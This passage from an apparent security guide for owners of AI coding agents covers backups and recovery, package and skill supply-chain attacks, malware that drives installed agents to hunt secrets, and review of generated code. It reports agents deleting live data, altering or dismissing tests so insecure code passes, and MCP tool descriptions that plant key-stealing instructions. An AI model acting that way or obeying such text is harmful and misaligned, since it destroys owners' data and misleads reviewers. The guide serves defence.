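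**Deletion prompts** catch some mistakes at the last moment. Cowork has such a prompt, but as of November 2026 Anthropic still advised users to give the agent a dedicated working folder and keep backups of important files. A prompt that appears only for deletions may not appear when a script empties a file. A user reports such a case in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* (_Z11), adding that Antigravity's Undo button didn't restore the files. Someone who replied on Google's forum said they couldn't reproduce the problem and asked whether the project was in Git, which would have provided another way to restore the files.

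**Separate credentials** matter most to anyone who runs a live service. On the example laptop, the owner could replace the cloud key with one that works only on a test copy of the website, and publish updates from an account that the agent can't use. The PocketOS case is also a reason to check what the hosting company lets each token do. If the company offers delayed deletion for live storage, the owner should turn it on so that someone has time to notice a mistaken deletion.

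### Testing the restore

Owners often don't discover that a backup is incomplete until they need it. To test one, the owner restores it to a new folder or a test server, opens some of the files and notes how long the restore took. Restoring over the originals is risky, because a bad backup would overwrite the good copy.

The test restore also shows how much data and time the owner would lose in a real deletion. Suppose the website takes orders and the hosting company backs up the database at 2 a.m. every night. If an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the owner loses 15 hours of orders. If the test restore took three hours, the site will be down until at least 8 p.m. Hourly backups would limit the loss to an hour of orders, but they wouldn't make the restore faster.

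### Repairing the damage

The first few minutes matter because further activity can destroy what remains. A sensible order is:

1. Stop the agent, and don't ask it to undo its work. Its next commands would rest on the same wrong picture of the machine.
2. Save the conversation and the list of commands, which show what ran and where.
3. Search the whole disk for a few of the missing file names, and look in the trash. Files deleted by a terminal command usually bypass the trash.
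4. If a token was involved, revoke it, then contact the hosting company. Railway had copies that PocketOS couldn't reach itself.
5. Restore the newest good backup to a separate place, compare it with what survived, and only then replace anything.

Recovery software, which looks for deleted data in the unused parts of a disk, is a last resort. Docker describes a developer whose agent wiped a Mac. By the time the developer tried to recover the files, the computer had overwritten the freed space with zeros, and none of them could be recovered. Many computers with solid-state drives clear freed space this way.

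If a browser agent deletes email, online documents or a live database managed through a hosting company's website, the owner depends on the site's trash folder and version history. These are often easier to use than a home backup, but sites usually keep deleted files and old versions only for a set time, and an agent signed in as the owner may be able to erase them sooner. For important accounts, the owner can periodically download a copy and store it where the agent can't reach it.

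### What can't be restored

A backup doesn't include work done after it was made, and it can also preserve a mistake. If an agent changes the amounts on a hundred invoices and nobody notices for three months, every backup from that period may contain the wrong figures. A few much older backups would let someone find the original amounts, but that person would still have to work out which later changes were correct.

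Actions that reach other people are harder to reverse. The owner can restore a deleted message but can't make a recipient forget one the agent sent by mistake. The owner may recover a payment, but only if the bank or the recipient agrees. Cancelling a leaked key prevents further use but doesn't retrieve data someone has already copied with it. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent a weekend renting out cars without their reservation records.

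## Checking the packages and extensions the agent installs

Strangers wrote much of the code that an agent puts on a computer. When the agent on the example laptop needs to resize images for the website, it will probably install a package, a published bundle of reusable code, instead of writing the code itself. Usually nobody reviews the package before the agent installs it, and it can bring in other packages, called dependencies. The security company Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine and about 70 on a typical computer, not counting dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

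### Installing a package can run its code

Most JavaScript packages come from npm, a public registry whose installer has the same name. A package can include scripts that run before or after installation, with the permissions of the account that started the install.

On October 8, 2026, a malicious release of Tensorlake's npm package used such a script to steal passwords and tokens. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's briefing *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that developers were exposed as soon as they installed the package, even if they never used it. Tensorlake sells sandboxes for AI-generated code, but developers install its package on their own machines, outside those sandboxes.

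Python's installer, pip, mostly copies files when a package comes ready-built, but a package in source form can run its own code during installation. In either format, the package's code runs when a program loads it.

Adding a local MCP server has a similar effect. For many servers, the start command in the agent's settings downloads a package and runs it, normally with the user's permissions.

A sandbox limits install scripts only if the installation happens inside it. Codex's default network block stops the download, so the agent may ask to run the install command with more access. The prompt may name only one package, but approving the command also lets install scripts from that package's dependencies run.

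A browser agent can recommend a package but normally can't install it on the host. A web chat that runs code in a server container installs the package there, where its install scripts can reach only the uploaded files and any keys the user has supplied. The host is exposed if the user runs the suggested install command in a terminal.

### From a suggestion to a running process

A package passes through five steps, and each one has its own check:

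1. The model chooses a name from its training, a README or a search. The owner can confirm that the package exists and is the right one.
2. The installer chooses a version, usually the newest that the project's rules allow. Pinning, which fixes an exact version, or a rule that delays new releases takes effect here.
3. The installer downloads the package and its dependencies. If the project has a lockfile, a record of exact versions and their digital fingerprints, the installer can reject a file that doesn't match.
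4. Install scripts run, unless the owner has disabled them.
5. A program loads the package, whose code runs with that program's rights. Only isolation limits the damage at this point.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. Registration is free, and neither npm nor the Python Package Index reviews first-time uploads. A developer or agent that later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

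In the best-known measurement, published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, then checked the package names against lists of real ones. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
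|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial, 2023–2024 | 5.2% on average |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open-source, 2023–2024 | 21.7% on average |
| Churilov | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.6% to 5.0% |

The best commercial models have barely improved since 2024, while DeepSeek's freely downloadable model has caught up with them. Smaller models that people run on their own computers can still do much worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports invented names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding requests and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to elicit them.

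All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of these names differ by one character from a real package's name, so a person could easily overlook the error.

Some names that look invented are correct in code. For example, a Python program loads the package `opencv-python` under the name `cv2`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such names as inventions, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Confusing the two names matters more with an agent, which may try to install a package called `cv2` when a program fails because `cv2` is missing. For less well-known packages, the name used in the code may be unregistered or registered by an attacker.

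Few invented names appear to get registered. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One of the 25 packages carried malware and two were empty, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during those months, and only one was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing the list.

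These figures leave out names that attackers had registered before the test, because the study counts any existing package as real. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries removed.

As a rough illustration, if an agent requested 350 packages a month, invented 4% of the names, and someone had registered 1% of those invented names, the agent would install a stranger's package by mistake about once every seven months. That package might be harmless. Churilov didn't test agents that can search a registry, but says searching could eliminate invented names. Searching would not help once an attacker has registered the name, because the agent would find the attacker's package.

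### The Nx compromise

An agent can install malicious code even when it requests the right package by its exact name, because an attacker may have taken over that package. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 1,300 npm packages, including the popular libraries Keyv and Cacheable, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

The compromise of Nx, a tool for building software projects, showed that such malware can also use the victim's agent. According to the maintainers' account, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an attacker stole a publishing token through a flaw in the project's automated build process and began publishing malicious versions on August 26, 2025. Developers were downloading Nx about 4 million times a week, as Kurmi (2025) notes in *s1ngularity*.

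After installation, a script collected passwords, tokens and login keys from Mac and Linux computers. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approvals turned off and prompted it in plain English to list files that might hold secrets. The malware published what it found in a public project under the victim's GitHub account.

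Some victims never chose to install Nx. An Nx extension for the VS Code editor installed the newest version of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to install it.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to expose over 6,700 private projects from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the published data.

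The ordinary script did most of the harm, and removing the agents would not have protected the victims' tokens. The AI search added little. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, but some installations had login or configuration problems. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default folder limits stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among 20,000 leaked files, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole incident.

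### How other malware uses an installed agent

An installed agent is useful to malware because it already has a login, permission to read files and a way to run commands. Malware that adds a command to the agent's settings can run again in later sessions, even after the user deletes the original package.

In February 2026, researchers found a worm called SANDWORM_MODE in at least 19 npm packages. According to CyberInsider, some of the packages imitated Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The worm added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools whose descriptions contained instructions for the model to read the user's keys and save copies for the attacker to collect (The Hacker News, 2026). Unlike the Nx malware, which used an agent once,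 this worm was designed to influence the user's later sessions.

Later worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and its variant Miasma, searched the home folder for agents' settings files and added a command that runs at the start of every session, according to Tenable. The October attack on Tensorlake's package also collected the configuration files of several AI tools.

Anyone who may have installed a malicious package should review the project folder and also check the MCP servers and hooks in the agent's settings, which are usually in the home folder.

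Some of this malware can also delete files when the owner tries to contain it. The Tensorlake malware could delete the user's home folder under certain conditions if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. SANDWORM_MODE contained a similar routine, off by default, that would run if the worm lost access to GitHub and npm. It is probably safest to shut down the infected computer first, then revoke its tokens from another one. Disconnecting the network while the malware is running could trigger the deletion.

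### Skills from public registries

A skill can combine instructions for the model with scripts for the computer. An install script needs only a package manager to run it, but a skill's instructions can also lead the agent to fetch or run something else. Checking only the skill's scripts therefore misses part of the danger.

Attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, early in its history. The security firm Koi Security disclosed the campaign, now called ClawHavoc, on February 1, 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole browser passwords, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more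 than a week old.

*SkillGate* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of listed skills are malicious. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a figure of 36.8% from an audit that counted skills with any security flaw. In one passage, the survey wrongly calls this the rate of malicious skills. A skill may have a flaw, such as careless password handling, even if its author is not an attacker.

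Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Jiang and colleagues describe a skill that became ClawHub's most downloaded after someone faked 4,000 downloads. Automated scans are also unreliable. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed about 23,702 of them, or 38%. A skill that passes one scanner may therefore be flagged by another.

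### Four levels of trust for a skill

Jiang and colleagues propose giving a skill more access in stages.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | See the skill's name and description | The description may try to make the agent load the rest |
| 2 | Read its instructions | The instructions may cause the agent to use its other tools |
| 3 | Carry out its actions, each with the user's approval or in a sandbox | A tired user may approve a harmful action, or the sandbox may permit one |
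| 4 | Carry out its actions without asking, within preset limits | The skill can misuse anything inside those limits |

The survey recommends starting untrusted skills at tier 1 and letting the harness, not the skill's own text, decide whether they move to a higher tier. It also warns that tier 2 offers little protection if the agent can still use its tools while reading. An owner can get the same benefit by reading the skill's files before installing it.

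The survey's suggestion to move a skill to tier 4 after a period of good behaviour is riskier. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied skills and added malicious code later. One such family had 1.7 million downloads. An owner who trusted the harmless version would also have trusted the malicious update. Trust should therefore apply to one version of a skill, and an update should return it to tier 3 until the owner has reviewed the changes.

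### A tampered Claude Code extension

Extensions need the same care, even when they have a well-known name. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security firm Phorion found the tampered version on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors that can't use Microsoft's. Nobody has reported a malicious version in Microsoft's marketplace.

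The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added a login key for the attacker and opened a connection that stayed open after the editor closed. It also set itself to start with the computer, so removing the extension would not have removed the backdoor. A bug often kept the login key from working on Macs, but the malware still sent the attacker details about the machine, including the names of settings that appeared to contain passwords or tokens.

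This extension was itself malicious, unlike the Claude Desktop extension in LayerX's calendar attack, which worked as designed. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* advises companies to treat coding assistants, editors, MCP servers and extensions as part of their software supply chain and to control their updates. An owner can do this by turning off automatic updates for extensions that can run commands and waiting a short time before installing new versions.

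### Five checks and what they miss

The owner first checks that the package exists, that its name matches the one in the project's official documentation, and that it has a plausible history. On npm, `npm view <package> time` lists the release dates. A package that first appeared last week under a name the model suggested deserves suspicion.

Attackers can take over a package even if it has a good history. Until GitHub announced a fix on October 2, 2026, they could publish new versions of some npm packages by registering a GitHub project name that the maintainer had abandoned. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

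Provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, is useful mainly as a warning when a package that normally has it lacks it. Recent genuine versions of Nx had provenance, and the malicious ones did not. But valid provenance does not show that the code is safe. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a real package that all had valid provenance.

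Next, the owner pins the exact version. With npm, `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's stated dependencies. Pinning keeps out later malicious updates but doesn't help if the pinned version is already bad. It also blocks security fixes until someone updates the pin. A tool outside the project can ignore the pin, as the Nx editor extension did. An MCP server is also unpinned if its start command ends in `@latest`, so the owner should replace that with a version number.

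Waiting to install new releases gives other people time to discover an attack. Kurmi argues that people detect most such attacks within 24 hours and recommends a two-day wait. He works for a company that sells this check, but recent cases support his argument. The registry removed the malicious versions of the main Nx package after about four hours and those of two smaller packages after nearly twelve. Researchers detected the Tensorlake release in about 11 minutes.

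A two-day delay before installing new releases would not stop a patient attacker. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that one campaign had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so the owner needs a way to make exceptions.

Disabling install scripts is the fourth check. npm has an `--ignore-scripts` option, and pnpm, an alternative installer, has blocked dependencies' scripts by default since version 10. For Python, pip's `--only-binary :all:` option blocks packages in source form. Some legitimate packages won't work without their scripts, so the owner may have to allow a few by name. An agent trying to get past a failed installation may remove the option, so the owner should check that it's still there in the approval prompt. Disabling scripts doesn't stop code that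 runs when a program loads the package, which is how the SANDWORM_MODE sample worked.

This table applies these four checks to the cases above.

| Case | Name and history | Older version pinned | Two-day delay | Install scripts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New malicious package under an invented name | Probably stops it | No help on first install | Helps if someone finds it in time | Helps if the attack uses a script |
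| Nx, August 2025 | Only the missing provenance | Stops it, unless a tool requests the newest version | Stops it | Stops it |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | No help | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| SANDWORM_MODE imitations, February 2026 | Probably stops it | No help on first install | Helps if someone finds it in time | No help |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No help | Stops it | Stops it | No help |

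The last check is to install the package and run it for the first time in a container or virtual machine that holds no keys. This limits the damage if the other checks fail, but it doesn't make the package safe. If the isolated environment shares the project folder with the host, the owner may later run the package's files on the host by starting the website there. Restricting which network destinations the environment can reach may not prevent theft, because the Nx malware sent stolen data to GitHub, which many developers need to allow.

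Keys can also be present during installation even if the agent never sees them. As of May 2026, a malicious package installed during the setup phase in Codex's cloud version could have read the task's secrets before the service removed them. It is safer to install dependencies first and add a key only for the step that needs it.

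## Reviewing generated code before it joins an existing system

Package checks and isolation limit what code can do while it runs on the owner's computer. They don't show whether the code is safe to connect to customers' data, a live website or other people's work. Someone has to review the code to determine that, and whether anyone does depends largely on where the code ends up.

### Three destinations for generated code

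In a shared repository, an agent usually proposes its work as a pull request, a set of edits that other people can read and comment on before someone merges them into the main copy. A build pipeline automatically builds, tests and often publishes the software whenever the repository changes. Code in a pipeline may run with the project's publishing keys before anyone has read it. A private tool stays on one computer and may never be reviewed.

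In Manus's example of a private tool, a colleague challenged its agent to build a Mac app that translates meetings and shows subtitles in real time. Manus says the app was working twenty minutes later, and that nobody had written code by hand or opened Xcode, Apple's programming tool. It doesn't mention anyone reviewing the code. A reviewer would have asked where the meeting audio goes, whether the app keeps transcripts, and how it stores the key for any translation service it uses. A user can't learn these things by approving the terminal commands that built the app.

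| Destination | Who might notice a flaw | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared repository | Reviewers, before the merge | The data of everyone who uses the software |
| Build pipeline | Automated checks, and often no person before the first run | Publishing keys and every later release |
| Private tool | Its owner | The owner's files, accounts and devices |

A browser agent's code needs the same review as a desktop agent's. A browser agent can create a private tool too, such as a script in an online spreadsheet, and it can propose or merge a change through GitHub's website if the user is signed in.

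### Why code that passes its tests can weaken security

Most tests confirm that a feature works for someone entitled to use it. They pass whether or not the code refuses everyone else. Generated code can weaken an existing system in several ways without failing such tests:

- **Missing authorization check.** Authorization decides whether a particular user may do something. The agent adds a new way to reach the data and leaves out the check that the old ways make.
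- **Duplicated but weaker control.** The agent writes its own version of a check the project already has, and the copy covers fewer cases.
- **Changed assumption.** One component relies on another to clean its input, and the agent's change bypasses the cleaning.
- **Exposed secret.** A key ends up in the code, a log or a published file.
- **Altered test.** The agent edits a test until it accepts what the code does.

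*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) describes several of these faults. Security specialists read 120 failed attempts by six leading models for the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally turned a strict check into a lenient one. GLM-5.3 wrote checks that the program never called. Kimi-K3 sometimes dismissed its own tests as too strict when they exposed a security flaw, and left the flaw in place.

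A secret can also leak without any fault in the program. *VibeGuard* (2026) traces a leak involving Claude Code to its packaging configuration, the settings that determine which files go into a release. A reviewer who reads only the application code would miss such a mistake.

Altered tests are easier to spot because the edit appears in the pull request. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at fixing real bugs. In 38 pairs, only one of the two attempts changed the program and left its tests and documentation alone, and in 37 of them that attempt was the successful one. Some changes require new tests, but a reviewer should ask why an existing test changed.

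### An export function that skips the ownership check

Suppose the website on the example laptop takes orders, and its owner asks the agent to let customers download an order as a spreadsheet. The project already has a function that fetches an order for display. The agent adds a second one below it:

```python
def get_order(user, order_id):
    order = db.orders.find(order_id)
    if order.owner_id != user.id:
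        raise Forbidden()
    return order

def export_order(user, order_id):
    order = db.orders.find(order_id)
    return to_csv(order)
```

The agent also writes a test that creates a customer and an order, exports the order and checks that the file has the right columns. The test passes, and the owner downloads an order and sees that the feature works.

The existing function checks that the person requesting an order owns it. The new one queries the database without this check, so any signed-in customer who supplies someone else's order number gets that person's name, address and purchases. Nothing crashes, and customers who export their own orders never notice a problem.

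The missing test uses two customers. The first places an order, the second tries to export it, and the test passes only if the website blocks the export. The test fails on the agent's code, but replacing the first line of `export_order` with `order = get_order(user, order_id)` makes it pass.

The agent could instead have copied the ownership comparison into the new function, which would also pass the two-customer test. But if the owner later changed `get_order` to block suspended accounts, the copy wouldn't change, and suspended customers could still export their orders. Calling the existing function avoids two versions of the same rule.

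### Studies that measure function and security

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents make this kind of mistake in real projects. The researchers found 186 features in open-source Python projects where a human programmer had written a vulnerable version and someone had later fixed it. They removed each feature, asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw, and ran separate tests for function and security.

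Wu and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent had to fill in missing functions in one task, write whole files in another, and rebuild a larger part of the project in a third. The security tests replayed an attack against the running program. Wang and colleagues used similar tasks to measure a smaller model before training it to write more secure code.

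| Study | Agent or model | Tasks | Works | Works and passes the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, a research framework, with Claude 4 Sonnet | 186 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 186 | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet | 186 | 41.4% | 5.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 35B, before extra training | 100 | 58.3% | 13.3% |
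| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 450 | About 90% | 25.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 450 | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 450 | 73.6% | 18.0% |

The newer models in Wu's study complete most tasks, but about 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions failed the security tests. An owner who accepted each solution as soon as it worked would usually have accepted a vulnerability too. The three studies used different tasks, so the differences between their results in the table don't measure progress.

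Such a flaw can be small. In one of Zhao's tasks, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in the web framework Django. The secure version performs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so it takes about as long as it does for other accounts. The agent's version returned immediately for those accounts, so an attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames exist.

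In one of Wu's tasks, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks to test them. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a parser's default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe mode. While testing its work, Kimi-K3 had found and fixed an ordinary bug but missed the security flaw.

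### Which flaws agents miss most

Wu and colleagues found that success varied widely by type of weakness. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, such as checking that data fits in the space reserved for it, produced code that worked and was secure. The rate was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for withholding sensitive information. The researchers' explanation is that a careful programmer adds a size check without being told to, but only the owner knows who may see a customer's address unless someone writes the rule down.

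Agents also did no better on security when they had less code to write. Each model's share of solutions that both worked and were secure was about the same or higher when the model rebuilt a large part of the project instead of filling in missing functions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code may lead an agent to recreate the original vulnerable design. Even a small addition to an old system therefore needs a security review.

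Adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both secure and working from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. Even with the added sentence, more than half of each model's solutions were insecure or didn't work. Rates stayed among the lowest for information exposure and for tasks where the program had to refuse to contact certain network addresses.

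### What the tests can't detect

A security test covers only the flaw its author had in mind. A solution that passes every test in these studies may contain a different vulnerability, so the reported rates of secure code are probably too high. Tests can also be wrong about whether code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a finding that an independent judge disputed 32.4% of the results from one benchmark's inherited tests, but only 1.4% where researchers wrote the checks by hand for each task.

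Most benchmarks also judge only the finished state. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a series of requests in the same project. Its main score gives credit if the final version passes, even if something broke along the way, so it also includes a stricter score that gives no credit in that case. The difference matters to a team that releases after every change, because customers would have used the broken versions.

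Memory can distort the results too. In *Recall Not Reasoning*, Compagna (2026) explains that the security company Endor Labs found agents had scored well on some tasks because the answer was still in the workspace or because the model recalled the published fix. The gap between function and security remained after the company corrected its scores. But Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced known code closely from memory, including its vulnerability.

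### Comparisons with human-written code

The benchmark results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had implemented insecurely, and most of Wu's tasks come from publicly reported vulnerabilities, so the original human versions would score zero on the security tests. This selection also means the benchmarks can't show what share of ordinary generated code is vulnerable.

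Real projects offer a fairer comparison between code by agents and code by people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and searched the added code in 8,933 of them for patterns that often indicate a security flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those by people. Passwords or keys written into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of those by people.

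The products differed more than the averages suggest. Claude Code's pull requests contained a suspicious pattern 9.5% of the time, about twice the human rate, but there were only 241 of them and they were much larger than the others. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of the merged pull requests from Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so Codex may have had easier work.

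Kraishan's method can find a password in the code but not a missing ownership check, because a missing check leaves no suspicious line to find. His results are good evidence that these agents weren't filling public projects with obvious flaws in 2025, but they provide little evidence about the policy mistakes that agents made most often in Wu's tests.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) also found little overall harm in agents' "silent" pull requests, which attracted no discussion. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of security vulnerabilities. However, a pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no net change, and the agents often introduced and fixed the same types of weakness.

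### Whether reviewers can keep up

Agents can increase the amount of code much faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

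| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human also fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that roughly nine times as many received no human review.

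The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas a simple decline in quality would probably have raised it. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues found that, after adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and reviewers left slightly more comments on them.

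This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality at that company, but it is weaker evidence about security, because people reverse changes when they notice a problem. The order export worked for every customer who used it honestly, so nobody would have reversed it. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, so they can't rule out a decline in quality. The company also had generous budgets and many new projects, and the results may differ for older systems.

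*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers comment less on code than they used to at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the rest. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Some of those were probably trivial, but a project can't assume that someone looked at a change just because it was merged.

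### Tracing flaws and outages to agents

According to *VibeGuard*, Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar had traced 74 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by March 20, 2026. The count doesn't measure outages or attacks, and it depends on evidence that a tool wrote the code. If a developer pastes in an agent's code and submits it without a label, any flaw in it looks like a human error.

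The PocketOS and Replit outages came from commands that agents ran directly, not from merged code. A team that wants to know whether agent-written changes cause outages has to record which changes an agent wrote and which change caused each incident. The company He and colleagues studied had a label for AI-written pull requests, but the researchers had no incident records to match with it.

### Build pipelines that run an agent

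Some projects run an agent inside the pipeline to sort bug reports, review pull requests or repair failed builds. The agent reads text from strangers, may hold a credential that can change the repository or publish a release, and runs with nobody watching for approval prompts. Someone who files a bug report containing a prompt injection could influence a job that has more authority over the project than most human contributors have.

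An attacker who steals a publishing token can affect everyone who installs the software, as in the Nx attack, which didn't need an agent in the pipeline. An agent in a pipeline usually runs on a server, so the developer's laptop is exposed only later, when the developer downloads and runs the altered project.

The safest arrangement separates reading from writing:

1. One job gives the outside text to the agent. It can read the repository but has no secrets and can't change anything.
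2. The agent produces a limited result, such as a label from a fixed list or a proposed edit.
3. A second job, with no model in it, checks the form of the result and uses the write credential to apply the label or open a pull request.
4. A person reviews the pull request before merging it, and a separate job with the publishing key runs only after the merge.

The second job has to treat the agent's result as untrusted. If that job runs the proposed code or inserts the agent's text into a shell command, an attacker could gain the write credential. Separating the jobs is also less convenient, because an agent can't repair a failed release on its own.

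A pull request can do harm before anyone reviews it, because many pipelines run its code to test it. On GitHub, tests of a pull request from a stranger's copy of the project normally run without the project's secrets, but tests of one from a branch inside the project can use any secrets that the job receives. A desktop agent signed in as the owner normally creates its branches inside the project, so its unreviewed code may run with those secrets. The owner can keep secrets out of test jobs and require a person's approval for any job that needs them.

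The files that define the pipeline need special protection because an agent that can edit them could add the publishing key to a test job or remove the approval step. Repository rules can require a particular person to approve changes to these files, but this only works if the agent isn't using that person's account.

### Stating the security requirements

The review begins before the agent writes anything. The owner writes down who may use the feature, what information it may return, which inputs it must refuse and which outside services it may contact. For the order export, that could be:

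- A customer may export only their own orders.
- The file must not include internal notes or payment details.
- The export must use the project's existing access check.
- The feature must not send the file anywhere except to the customer's browser.

These sentences supply the policies that agents rarely guess. They also give the reviewer something definite to check, which "make it secure" doesn't.

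The evidence for written guidance is mixed. The older agents in Zhao's study already had a general security reminder. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid raised its combined rate only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking the model to identify the likely weaknesses on its own raised the rate to 14.5% but reduced the share of working solutions from 57.0% to 50.0%. A requirement that names the actual customers and data may work better because it is more specific, but neither study tested that. The owner should still expect to find requirements that the agent has missed.

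### Inspecting the change and its permissions

The reviewer should first check whether the change gives the code new permissions, such as new database rights, wider access tokens or new network destinations, and whether it edits the pipeline or changes or deletes tests. New dependencies need the package checks as well. A ten-line change that lets the website's database account read every table deserves more attention than a hundred lines of page layout.

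The reviewer next follows the data. In the export example, this means finding every place where the project reads an order and checking whether each one uses `get_order`. The search has to go beyond the changed lines because the problem is a line missing from them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found recurring weaknesses in agents' security work, including text patterns that are slow to process, injection flaws and file paths that reach outside the intended folder. These are worth searching for in any change that handles outside input.

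Large changes are harder to review. In Kraishan's study, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Claude Code's pull requests also had the longest wait for human review among the five agents. The owner can ask the agent to separate a new feature from any cleanup of old code, so that the reviewer doesn't have to find one changed check among hundreds of renamed variables.

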